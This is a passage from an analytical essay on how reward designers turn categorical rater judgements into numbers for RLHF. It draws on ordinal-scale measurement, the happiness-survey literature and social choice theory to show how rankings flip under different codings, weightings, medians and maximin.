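In DPRM, the designers assign numbers to the categories that raters choose. In their table, the step from "not helpful, harmless" to "neutral helpful, harmless" counts three times as much as the next step, to "helpful, harmless". Raters did not supply this ratio, and a rater who thinks the two steps are equal would have chosen the same categories.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values is meaningful, so 1, 2, 3 could just as well be 1, 2, 300. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the differences are meaningful too, although the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Twenty degrees isn't twice as hot as ten, but the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal after conversion to Fahrenheit. Conversion also doesn't change which of two averages is higher, so the town with the higher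 mean temperature in Celsius also has the higher mean in Fahrenheit. On an ordinal scale, a recoding that keeps the order of the values can change which average is higher.

The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* distinguishes two reasons for doubting that ratings form an interval scale. The first is that the thing being rated may have no magnitude. If pain had none, for example, nobody could sensibly claim that an injection hurts one person as much as another. The second is that it has magnitude, but equal steps in people's ratings don't match equal differences in it. Helpfulness seems to have magnitude, at least roughly, since people readily call one response slightly or far better than another. Most of the evidence concerns the second doubt.

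### Stochastic dominance and the flip points

Some comparisons come out the same whatever numbers the designers choose. Response A first-order stochastically dominates response B if, at every level of the scale, at least as many raters place A at that level or higher, and at some level more do. As noted earlier, this guarantees A the higher mean. Nothing weaker can guarantee it under every increasing coding. To see why, build the mean up from the bottom. Every rater contributes at least the lowest value $v_1$, those who reach the second level add the first gap, and so on:

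$$\text{mean}=v_1+\sum_{k=2}^{K}(v_k-v_{k-1})\,G_k$$

Here K is the number of levels, $v_k$ is the number attached to level k, and $G_k$ is the share of raters at level k or above. The difference between two means is a sum of the gaps between adjacent levels' numbers, each multiplied by a difference in shares. If the gaps are positive, B can have the higher mean only if at least one difference in shares favours it. A designer can then put B ahead by widening the corresponding gap until it outweighs all the others.

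The ten raters use only four of the categories, and these are the shares that reach each level above the lowest:

| Level | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not helpful, harmless" or better | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| "neutral helpful, harmless" or better | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 |
| "helpful, harmless" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |

No response dominates another. Q beats P on the first two rows but is far behind on the third. R beats P only on the first row and beats Q only on the third.

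So all three comparisons depend on the gaps. If "not helpful, harmful" has the value x and the rest of the table stays as it is, P's mean is (9 + x)/10. P falls below Q once x is below −4, and below R once x is below −7. Q's mean is simply the value of "neutral helpful, harmless", so R passes Q once that value drops below 0.2. By changing both numbers, a designer can produce any order at all:

| "not helpful, harmful" | "neutral helpful, harmless" | P | Q | R | Ranking |
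|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | P, Q, R |
| −5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Q, P, R |
| −8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Q, R, P |
| −3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | P, R, Q |
| −8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | R, P, Q |
| −9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | R, Q, P |

Every row keeps the categories in the same order, so none of them contradicts a single rater.

Some reversals occur without a value as extreme as −9, which may look contrived. The reward table has five distinct levels, and the obvious default for anyone with no view about the gaps between them is to space them equally, from 0 to 4. This gives P 3.6, R 3.2 and Q 3, which moves R above Q.

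Designers also decide part of the order of the categories. "Helpful, harmful" is more helpful than "neutral helpful, harmless" but less safe, so the labels alone don't determine which ranks higher. The same is true of two other pairs. None of these pairs affects P, Q or R, but on other prompts designers have to rank them before anyone can check for dominance.

### The dispute over averaged happiness

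Economists have had much the same argument about averaging survey answers about happiness. In the General Social Survey, which has long been run in the United States, people say whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, asked when such answers show that one group is happier on average than another.

Without assumptions about how happiness is distributed, survey answers can almost never establish which of two groups is happier. A ranking requires that nobody in the happier group chooses the lowest answer and nobody in the other group chooses the highest. The share of the happier group choosing the highest answer must also be at least as large as the share of the other group choosing the middle one. This is stricter than dominance because two people who both say "pretty happy" needn't be equally happy,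 and one group's members might all be near the bottom of that band while the other's are near the top. In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine well-known findings and found that none met the condition. In one international survey, none of the 1,300 Malaysian respondents said "not at all happy", but people in every other country had used all four answers, so even Malaysia could not be ranked against any of them.

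Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a normal curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that this settles the ranking only if the groups have exactly the same variance. Suppose group 1 has the higher mean, and recode each person's happiness h as $e^{ch}$, which stretches the top of the scale. A group with mean μ and variance σ² then has a new mean of

$$e^{\,c\mu+\frac12 c^2\sigma^2}$$

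The variance is multiplied by c² and the mean only by c, so with enough stretching the more varied group comes out ahead. If group 1 is itself the more varied, stretching the bottom of the scale does the job. The ranking flips at

$$c=\frac{2(\mu_1-\mu_2)}{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2}$$

where a negative c means stretching the bottom. Bond and Lang rejected equal variances in every case they tested.

They use the skewness of American incomes and wealth to show how much stretching a reversal takes. When the average country's happiness is made as skewed as American wealth, Nigeria is the happiest of 59 countries if the top is stretched and the least happy if the bottom is. They also revisit an estimate of how much unemployment hurts compared with inflation. If happiness is normally distributed, one percentage point of unemployment does as much damage as 1.73 points of inflation. A modest stretch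 at the top (c = 0.375) makes the two equally bad, and a stretch approaching the skewness of incomes makes the estimated effect of unemployment positive, though no longer distinguishable from zero.

Bond and Lang point out that stretching the bottom of the scale is equivalent to giving the least happy people more weight. Likewise, the −3 in the reward table can be read as a measurement or as extra weight given to rater 1.

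The main reply is that these recodings are possible but implausible. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) argue in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?* that reversals require people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way, and that existing evidence suggests they use it almost linearly. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables.

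Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how people space the answers on a rating scale. Their index of unevenness is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers, divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap covers the whole scale. In an online experiment, 1,127 people in the US and the UK rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then moved sliders to show how far apart they had taken the answers to be. The sliders started in random positions so that the layout wouldn't suggest equal gaps.

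Among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average unevenness was 0.17. About 36% said they meant the steps to be equal, roughly another third scored below 0.2, and very few exceeded 0.5. Other methods gave similar figures. In one, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units. The gaps in actual height between neighbouring ratings had an unevenness of 0.14.

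Kaiser and Lepinteur also reran the regressions in 73 economics papers on wellbeing. If any increasing recoding is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign. If unevenness is capped at the levels people typically show, 25% can, and almost none of the statistically significant main results can. The sizes of the estimates are much less robust than their signs. In American polling data, the extra income needed to make up for being unemployed is about $226,000 a year if the steps between categories are equal. Under recodings with an unevenness of up to 0.2, it ranges from $186,000 to $312,000.

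Bond and Lang are right about the logic, and the replies are fairly convincing about the direction of well-established effects. That is only partly reassuring for reward tables, because averaging ratings means trading one rater's large loss against several other raters' small gains, and the survey evidence leaves the relative sizes uncertain.

In the ten-rater example, the ranking is P, R, Q when the five levels are equally spaced. On the same index, an unevenness of only 0.08, about half the average respondent's, is enough to reverse R and Q. Reversing P and Q takes 0.20, and reversing P and R takes 0.29. The order of R and Q is therefore very uncertain, P's lead over Q holds up to about the limit of ordinary scale use, and P's lead over R is somewhat more secure. The reward table itself has an unevenness of 0.29, well above the survey average.

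These benchmarks may be too optimistic for DPRM. A scale numbered from 0 to 10 encourages people to imagine equal steps, but six verbal categories that mix helpfulness with harm do not. The drop into "harmful" is unlikely to be the same size as the drop from "helpful" to "neutral helpful".

### Different people on the same scale

So far the steps between answers could be uneven, but they were the same for every rater. Raters may also differ in where they draw the lines between answers. A strict rater might call a response "not helpful" when a lenient one, who thinks equally well of it, calls it "neutral helpful". If one of Q's raters were strict rather than lenient in this way, Q's mean would fall by 0.15, which is more than P's lead over Q.

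Bond and Lang tested for such differences wherever a survey offered at least four answers, because with three the data can't separate happier people from people with lower standards. They assumed that some recoding makes happiness normally distributed in each group, and tested whether the groups then shared the same threshold for the top answer. They rejected a shared threshold every time. Among European men, for example, the threshold varied with age. Stricter standards could explain part of why middle-aged people in many countries report less satisfaction than the young and the old.

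Survey researchers have two standard ways to detect differences in how people use a rating scale. Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people, which respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the ratings suggest that people use the scale differently. Calibration questions do the same with anything all respondents can observe alike, such as a picture. A designer could have every rater judge the same few language model responses, but raters may sincerely disagree about how good a response is, which makes it harder to isolate differences in how they use the scale.

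Kaiser and Lepinteur found that personal characteristics together explain less than 6% of the variation in how unevenly people space the points on a scale. Respondents with more education, and those who identified as white, spaced the points slightly more evenly. Because personal characteristics explain so little of the variation, it is hard to correct for uneven spacing by adjusting for demographic groups.

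### Graded feedback on AI responses

The same problems occur among people who rate AI systems. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied ratings of harm on a scale from "not harmful" to "completely harmful". They warn that some raters may use only the two ends while others cluster around a few scores. Their model therefore separates how severe a violation seems to a rater from the score the rater gives it, and does not assume that all raters use the scale in the same way.

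They then check two things about each rater. The first is whether items the rater scores higher are more likely to count as unsafe by a separate standard, either trained raters' binary verdicts or the judgements of the rest of the crowd. The second is whether the rater tends to score unsafe items higher than safe ones. Both checks use only the order of the scores. Passing them shows that a rater is sensitive to severity, but not that their step from 1 to 2 equals their step from 3 to 4.

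*Rating the Raters* (2026) uses the Rasch model, a statistical model that estimates how hateful a comment is separately from how readily each rater flags hate speech. On a scale calibrated with human ratings, every language model tested flagged comments more readily than the median human. Models from the same provider could differ widely, and more capable models tended to flag less. DPRM's training ratings also came from a language model, so the choice of model may have shifted votes from one category to another before the reward table was applied.

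Developers often collect graded judgements and then discard the grades. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) describes well-known RLHF projects in which raters indicated how much better one response was than another, for instance on a scale from −4 to 4, but developers trained the reward model on little more than which response raters preferred.

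That avoids a hand-made table, but the Bradley–Terry formula still assigns sizes, based on how often raters choose each response. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example of how this goes wrong. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous medical advice. Because the shares are about the same, the formula assigns both improvements about the same size.

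When developers keep the grades, they usually assume equal steps between them. Zhang and colleagues treat a difference of one point on a 1-to-5 scale as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one, so a move from 1 to 3 counts the same as a move from 3 to 5. When they train their mean-and-variance model, they set the corresponding cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5, which is also a design choice.

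Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters to put a monetary value on the difference between two responses. They had five people state how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs, and fitted rewards to the amounts. In one pair, the worse response was only a spreadsheet error message, and the stated value of replacing it was 6.34. In another, both responses were accurate but the better one was more formal and informative, and the stated value was 0.13. On pairs held out from training, a model trained on the amounts predicted the stated values with 56% less squared error than one trained only on the choices.

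This is good evidence that choices alone lose information about intensity. It is less certain that the amounts form an interval scale, because nobody actually paid and the method assumes that each extra dollar matters equally. Whitfill and Slocum are also trying to recover one developer's preferences, so adding up dollars across people with different interests would require another assumption about how to compare them.

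Grades can be useful without any assumption about the size of the steps between them. Kagrecha and colleagues asked 39 people in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then tried to predict how half of the group had answered from the answers of a few people in the other half. They compared a simple method based on the observed shares of answers with a neural network that also learned each person's habits. To match the simple method's performance with 18 people, the network needed about 17 people when answers were reduced to two points, but only about ten when they were reduced to five. This is probably partly because some people grade more harshly than others, and a very low mark from a harsh person is less alarming than the same mark from a generous one.

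They scored the predictions on the share of people at or below each point of the scale. Dominance compares these same shares, and calculating them doesn't require deciding how far apart the points are. Designers could train a reward model for DPRM's categories in the same way once they had put the categories in order. Its error measure would no longer depend on the reward table, but designers would still need the table to calculate the mean at the last step, if they wanted it.

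### The median and majority judgment

A designer who distrusts every table of numbers for the categories could score a response by its median rating, which requires only that the categories be ordered. The median is the category chosen by the middle rater when the raters are lined up from most to least favourable. Changing the numbers while keeping their order doesn't change which category that is. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that rankings by median happiness are unaffected by recoding for the same reason.

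Ten raters give two middle ratings, and a common convention takes the less favourable as the median. P and R then both have a median of "helpful, harmless", while Q has "neutral helpful, harmless". Majority judgment, a voting method designed by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, breaks such ties by removing one median rating from each tied response and comparing the new medians, repeating until they differ. After two removals, P's median is still "helpful, harmless", but R's is "not helpful, harmless". The final order is P, R, Q, regardless of the numbers attached to the categories.

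The median, however, ignores how bad the worst ratings are. Rater 1 could have rated P much lower without changing its median. Four of the ten raters could call P useless and harmful, and its median would still be higher than that of a response all ten found adequate. P's mean under the reward table would then be −0.6. This seems a serious defect for ratings of harm, because serious harms may well fall on a minority of users.

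Medians are also coarse. With six categories and a handful of raters, many responses will tie, and an improvement for a rater away from the middle often leaves the median unchanged. The median also lacks separability, as Macé's three-voter example showed.

Even with the median, PPO needs a numerical reward to weigh against the KL penalty, so a developer would have to convert the median categories back into values such as 1 and 0.5. Those values would affect how strongly training favours P over Q, but not whether it does. Using the median also assumes that raters mean the same thing by "neutral helpful", since a stricter panel would produce lower medians for the same responses.

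## Whether one rater's units can be compared with another's

Any rater who moves a response from "not helpful, harmless" up to "neutral helpful, harmless" raises its total by 1.5. Raters could all space the categories exactly as the reward table does and still differ in how much that step matters to them. For example, one might have asked for a limerick and another for the safe dose of a medicine. The mean makes sense as a judgement about welfare only if the step is worth the same to both, an assumption economists call unit comparability. Averaging doesn't require level comparability, the assumption that we can say which of the two people is better off.

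### Four invariance conditions

Economists make such assumptions precise by listing the changes to people's utility numbers that would lose no real information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these changes to converting a length from centimetres to inches. A welfare rule respects an assumption if its ranking stays the same after every change the assumption permits. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) call this requirement information invariance in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. In the table, $u_k$ is rater k's utility and every multiplier is positive.

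| Condition | Permitted change to rater k's numbers | Comparisons between raters | Does the mean keep its ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal non-comparability | any increasing function, a different one for each rater | neither levels nor gains | no |
| Cardinal non-comparability | $a_k u_k + b_k$ | neither levels nor gains | no |
| Ordinal level comparability | one increasing function, the same for everyone | who is better off than whom | no |
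| Cardinal unit comparability | $a u_k + b_k$, with the same $a$ for everyone | whose gain is larger | yes |

Adding a separate constant to each rater's numbers doesn't change how the mean ranks responses. If all of rater 1's numbers go up by 10, every response's total goes up by 10, so the gaps between responses stay the same.

If we instead multiply rater 1's numbers by five, P gets −15 from rater 1, Q gets 2.5 and R gets 5. The means become −0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, so Q wins and P drops from first place to last. Yet rater 1 still prefers R to Q and Q to P, and the gap between P and Q in rater 1's numbers is still seven times the gap between Q and R.

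Q overtakes P once the multiplier passes 9/7, or about 1.29, so five is more than enough. R wins once the multiplier passes 7. Any of the three responses can therefore win, depending on the unit we choose for one person's utilities.

The mean also fails under ordinal level comparability. The recodings in the last section applied the same increasing function to every rater's rewards, and ranking by the mean produced all six possible orders. Applying the same increasing function to everyone doesn't change maximin's ranking, but adding a different constant to each rater's rewards can.

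Some rules don't require comparing raters' units or levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a head-count rule, familiar from measures of poverty, that counts how many people fall below zero. No rater falls below zero under Q, one does under P and four do under R, so the rule ranks Q first, P second and R third. It requires only that zero mean the same thing for everyone, for instance that the response was no better and no worse than getting no answer. However, the rule ignores how far below zero anyone falls.

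### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no acceptable rule exists under ordinal non-comparability. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, restates the theorem for rules that start from utilities. With at least three options and at least two people, an acceptable rule must rank the options for every possible list of utilities. It must put one option above another whenever everybody prefers it. Its ranking of two options may depend only on people's utilities from those two, and no single person's preferences may settle every comparison.

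Sen extended Arrow's theorem in 1970 to cardinal non-comparability, where each person's numbers carry the sizes of their gaps as well as their order but can't be compared with anyone else's. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains why the extra information doesn't help. Rater 1's gap between P and Q is large only in relation to some other gap, such as the one between Q and R, and the independence condition excludes R from any comparison of P with Q. That leaves rater 1's two scores, −3 and 0.5, which we can multiply by a positive number and shift to get any other two numbers in the same order. Only the order remains, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

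The mean meets all of Arrow's other conditions, so it has to rely on comparisons between people. Roberts adds that if we allow comparisons of units but not of levels, the only rules left are weighted sums of utilities, apart from how they break ties. Anonymity makes the weights equal, which gives the theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers again.

### Where training makes the comparison

In DPRM, the designers make the comparison when they apply one reward table to everybody's votes. If one point on the table's scale were worth $a_k$ to rater k, a utilitarian would want to maximise

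$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k\,v(c_k)$$

The designers set every $a_k$ to 1. The votes are no evidence for or against this choice, because a rater who cared twice as much about every step would still tick the same categories.

In practice, averaging can also require level comparability, because the separate constants cancel only if the same people rate every response. Suppose one of P's raters is strict and scores everything one point lower than the others would. If that person also rates Q, both means fall by 0.1. If someone else replaces them on Q's panel, only P's mean falls, and P loses its lead over Q.

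*PEBS* (2026), a proposal for calibrating reward models, describes this problem with scores from 0 to 100. Some raters stretch the scale, some compress it and some start from a different baseline, so a model that pools their scores fits an average rater who matches none of them. The paper proposes a form of partial pooling, in which developers estimate each rater's use of the scale separately but pull the estimate towards the group's when they have little data on that rater.

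Recalibrating raters to match one another should work well for differences in how they habitually use the scale. But we can't tell from the scores whether someone uses the whole scale out of habit or because more is at stake for them. If rater 1's −3 reflects higher stakes, recalibrating rater 1 to match the others removes part of what a utilitarian wants to count.

Pairwise choices don't make raters' units comparable. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 1 means that a rater chooses the higher-reward response about 73% of the time. If developers fitted a separate reward to each rater, they would be measuring how strongly a rater prefers a response by how consistently the rater chooses it, so a careless rater with a great deal at stake would look almost indifferent.

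Fitting one reward to all raters still compares their units, but implicitly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the resulting score depends on how developers sample raters' comparisons, what they assume about the labels and which loss function they use, so it isn't a neutral measure of "human preference". Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the choices without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

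### Scepticism and the replies to it

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins responded to doubts about comparing people's well-being by restricting welfare economics to changes that help somebody and hurt nobody. He treated all other changes as political questions. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, lists this as one of five responses to the problem. An economist who followed Robbins could not rank P, Q and R, because every choice between two of them leaves somebody worse off.

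Arrow had no objection to adding utilities if there was something to add, but he questioned where the numbers come from. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, quote him saying that he would like to be a utilitarian, and then asking, "What are those objects we are adding up?"

One possible common unit is money, which Whitfill and Slocum used by asking raters to price the difference between two responses. Pivato objects that money favours the rich, who generally get less out of each extra dollar and can therefore bid more for what they want. Sen instead assumed some form of comparability and worked out which rules it allows. That produced a very successful theory, but anyone who rejects the assumption can dismiss the results.

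Pivato himself, building on another idea of Sen's, defends rough comparisons and gives up on exact ones. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are dying of haemorrhagic fever, hardly anyone would deny that Zara is better off. People also compare themselves with their past and future selves, who may have different personalities and desires, for example when they decide whether to start psychotherapy. Someone who can do that can presumably make at least some comparisons with other people.

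In the ten-rater example, rough comparisons of units can be enough to rank some of the options. Suppose we know only that nobody's unit is worth more than m times anybody else's. If m is below 9/7, P has the highest total whatever the exact units are. If m is between 9/7 and 2, P and Q are both certain to beat R, but either could beat the other. If m is above 2, the order of every pair is uncertain. So a designer who trusts the common table to within a factor of 1.5 can rule out R, but has no basis for choosing P over Q.

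Harsanyi's more ambitious reply, in a 1977 book, was to make direct comparisons based on preferences over gambles that determine which person one will be and in what situation. Anyone with such preferences can compare being rater 1 and getting response P with being rater 2 and getting response Q. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, notes that nobody can observe these preferences and that such comparisons remain controversial.

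Harsanyi's theorem about sums can't replace comparisons between raters' units. If we double rater 1's utilities and halve rater 1's weight, the weighted sum doesn't change, so we can't tell from society's preferences which utilities and weight are right. Mononen credits this criticism to Sen, John Broome and John Weymark. *The Sign Estimator* includes a condition that society treat users symmetrically, but equal weights don't determine society's preferences until someone chooses a unit for each user's utility.

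This difficulty arises only with sums. Mononen considers a society that ranks options by a mixture of average utility and the utility of the worst-off person. Its preferences have a kink wherever one person replaces another as the worst off, and at those points the two are equally well off. An observer could therefore infer the comparisons between people's utilities from society's choices. This works however small the weight on the worst-off person, provided it is not zero.

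Sen and Weymark also objected that utilities measured by gambles need not measure welfare. Suppose a strawberry gives Ann a quarter as much welfare as a banana, and a coconut gives her none. Because she dislikes risk, she is indifferent between the strawberry and a coin toss between the other two. On a scale from 0 for the coconut to 1 for the banana, the strawberry's gamble utility is 0.5, but its welfare is 0.25. Adding up gamble utilities therefore mixes people's welfare with their attitudes to risk, so the result isn't the total welfare that classical utilitarians meant. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that welfare has no size apart from people's choices, but then needs some other reason to call the sum a total of welfare.

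### Scaling every rater from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism, Macé's benchmark rule that rescales each rater's numbers to run from 0 to 1 before adding them, seems to avoid all this. Rater k's rescaled number for response x is

$$s_k(x)=\frac{u_k(x)-\min_z u_k(z)}{\max_z u_k(z)-\min_z u_k(z)}$$

| Response | Rater 1 | Each of raters 2 to 6 | Each of raters 7 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
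| Q | 0.875 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.875 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The totals reproduce the reversal of Q and R described earlier. Multiplying rater 1's original numbers by five doesn't change the totals, because the rescaling cancels the factor of five. The economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, who first derived the rule from axioms, concluded that social choice doesn't need interpersonal comparisons after all.

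Baccelli argues that the rule makes comparisons in another form. Changing a person's unit or adding a constant doesn't affect the ratio between two gaps in that person's utilities, so we can compare one person's ratio with another's. For example, Q lies 87.5% of the way from worst to best for rater 1 and 75% of the way for rater 7, and relative utilitarianism uses these figures. The Borda count, which scores each option by how many others each person ranks below it, also compares facts about different people, though these may not be facts about welfare.

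Both rules make such comparisons possible by giving up Arrow's independence condition. Suppose we add a response S that all ten raters find useless and harmful. It becomes everyone's worst option (tied with P for rater 1), and the totals change to 9 for P, 8.75 for Q and 8 for R. Q is now ahead of R again, although no rater has changed their mind about either.

With S included, adding 3 to each reward in the table and dividing the result by 4 gives the rescaled ratings. Averaging the table is therefore the same as relative utilitarianism whenever every rater's best and worst options fall in the top and bottom categories. Designers could use this to defend a common table by arguing that everyone's range from the worst answer to the best should count equally.

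The philosopher Daniel Hausman has criticised comparing people by scaling each person's preferences between their best and worst options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with one person who is content with cheap food and another who is satisfied only by caviar. The scaling counts them as equally well off when each gets what they like, which isn't obviously fair. The rescaling in the table above is worse, because it gives every rater's range a length of 1 even though rater 1's runs from a harmful answer to a good one and the ranges of raters 2 to 6 run only from an adequate answer to a good one.

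The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond accepted in 2004 that social choice requires comparisons of *something*, but they doubted this was very profound, since even picking a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that the choice between comparing welfare and comparing other personal data is the basic one in the field. He seems to be right, at least for designing a reward, because calling a method free of comparisons can stop people asking why a rank or a 0-to-1 range should count the same for everyone.

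Baccelli shows that ranking options by the product of people's utilities also avoids Arrow's impossibility result, while keeping his independence condition and needing no common unit. The utilities must be positive, and each person's must have a fixed zero. Multiplying one person's utilities by a constant then changes every product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

### Three rules as sums in different units

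Caradonna and Raines try to supply what Arrow said was missing. They look for an outside thing against which to measure everybody's utility, and their candidate is any change to the state of the world that comes in amounts. Write $\varphi_t(x)$ for the state x after t units of the change. It serves as a unit for a person's utility u if

$$u(\varphi_t(x))=u(x)+t$$

for every state and every feasible amount. Money works like this for someone to whom an extra pound is always worth the same, however many pounds they already have. Utilities are comparable, on this definition, if a single kind of change serves as the unit for everyone. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner with comparable utilities must add them up if the planner uses only differences in utility and accepts independence, strong Pareto and anonymity.

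When people have preferences over gambles, the change consists of moving probability between outcomes. Three familiar rules then turn out to be sums in different units:

| The change that serves as a unit | Utilities in that unit | Adding them gives |
|---|---|---|
| move a fixed amount of probability from some outcomes to others | gamble utilities, divided by each person's gain from the move | Harsanyi's weighted sum |
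| move a fixed amount from the worst outcome to the best | gamble utilities with the same range for everyone | relative utilitarianism |
| multiply the chance of every outcome except the worst by the same factor | logarithms of gains above the worst outcome | the Nash product |

If people's preferences vary enough, the only other possibilities are mixtures of the fixed and proportional changes. Caradonna and Raines derive this for money prizes, where everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes, but raters of language models often disagree about which outcomes those are.

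We can still apply the theory to the ten raters if we treat the reward table's numbers as gamble utilities. A common unit has to be something everyone wants more of, and with only P, Q and R available there is none, because no shift of probability among the three benefits all ten raters. Raters 2 to 6 gain only if probability moves away from Q. Rater 1 then gains only if R receives more than seven times as much of that probability as P, but raters 7 to 10 gain only if P receives more than three times as much as R.

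Adding S, the response everyone finds useless and harmful, makes many common units possible, and the winner depends on which one is used. If the unit is a shift of probability from S to Q, a complete shift is worth 3.5 points to every rater, so all ten get the same weight and P wins, as it does under the mean. If the unit is instead a shift from S to an even mixture of P and Q, a complete shift is worth 1.75 points to rater 1 and 3.75 to each of the others. Dividing each rater's scores by these gains gives rater 1 more than twice the weight of any other rater, and Q wins.

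Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between units requires further economic or moral reasons, and they don't claim that comparable utilities match what people feel. Their theory is a good answer to the complaint that gamble utilities are an arbitrary choice, because most other ways of representing the same preferences have no common unit. It doesn't settle how much rater 1 should count. They also show that money can fail as a common unit. In their example, two taxes on three households raise the same revenue. Summing the households' utilities in a common unit favours one tax, but summing the money value of their losses favours the other.

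### Ratings that don't measure welfare

All of this assumes that ratings measure how good a response is for the rater. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes other roles that raters may have, such as extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also tended to turn away candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

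On that understanding, ten ratings are ten attempts at the same answer. Only the designers' scale matters, so the raters' own units don't need to be compared, and the mean is a sensible estimate as long as the errors cancel out.

Ratings can also be evidence about a fact, such as whether a stated dose is correct. This again involves no welfare comparison, but the mean may be the wrong calculation, because the share of raters who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. Suppose P is either helpful and harmless or useless and harmful, that both seemed equally likely before anyone rated it, and that raters judge independently and are right 70% of the time. A nine-to-one split in P's favour then makes the first possibility nearly 900 times as likely as the second, so P's expected reward is about 0.995 instead of 0.6. If R is either helpful or not, the same calculation on its six-to-four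 split gives about 0.69, which is above Q's 0.5. Raters often make the same mistakes, so real figures would be less extreme.

If the goal is to learn what a community prefers, we need to estimate the spread of opinion within it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* therefore recommends passing on the percentage who hold each view rather than a simple yes or no. DPRM's vote shares do this, but turning them into one reward also requires deciding how much different people's preferences should count.

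Finally, raters may act as representatives of the public, like a small legislature. Their ratings are then votes, and averaging treats voters equally by giving each the same ballot with the same limits. This replaces the question about units of welfare with one about fairness. The same paper suggests majority rule as a starting point, particularly when people vote on many issues and those who lose on one can win on another. It also holds that raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample, which few panels are.

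Treating ratings as votes can still require comparisons between raters, because grades that are supposed to mean something have to mean the same to all voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that otherwise an A from a lenient grader may be no stronger a signal of quality than a B from a strict one. A designer can avoid this requirement by treating the grades purely as ways of awarding points, but then the total can't support claims about how helpful people found a response.

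DPRM fits poorly with the readings that make averaging harmless. Li and colleagues chose personas such as the strict scientist and the impulsive teenager because they would react differently, so the ratings can't be ten guesses at the designers' opinion. Nobody chose the personas as representatives, either. The ratings are closest to evidence about what a population prefers. But "harmful" also covers misleading information, which is often a matter of fact. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends separating these kinds of question and handling each in its own way, which is difficult with DPRM's combined categories.

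### Why raters disagree, and when averaging is safe

Mistakes explain only a minority of disagreements. Zhang and colleagues sorted conflicting preferences by cause, allowing each disagreement to have several. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other, differences over length to 38% and 44%, and ambiguous requests to 20% and 22%. In one case, a user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. A rater could prefer either without making a mistake. Even errors don't always produce simple noise, since raters may notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters.

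So the assumption that everyone is estimating one right answer fails for most of these disagreements. The assumption of equal units may still do little harm in many of them. Somebody who wanted 53 words and got 356 has lost a little time, probably about as much as anyone else would. Assuming equal units is riskier for disagreements over safety, because a response that mildly pleases most people could seriously harm one person.

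Unequal units also matter less if they are unrelated to what people prefer. In a large panel, people who care a lot will then make up about the same share of a response's supporters as of its opponents, and the plain mean will usually rank responses as a correctly weighted mean would. The plain mean goes wrong when the people who object are also the people with the most at stake. This overlap is quite likely for someone who needed the answer and found it harmful, as rater 1 may have.

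## Maximin: ranking responses by the worst-off

A designer who suspects that rater 1 has more at stake than the others might let rater 1's verdict on P decide the matter, instead of giving it a tenth of the weight. Maximin has this effect. It scores a response by the lowest utility that anyone gets from it,

$$W(y)=\min_k u_k(y)$$

and ranks responses by that score. With the reward table's numbers, Q scores 0.5, R scores −1 and P scores −3. Q comes first, and P, the winner under the mean, comes last.

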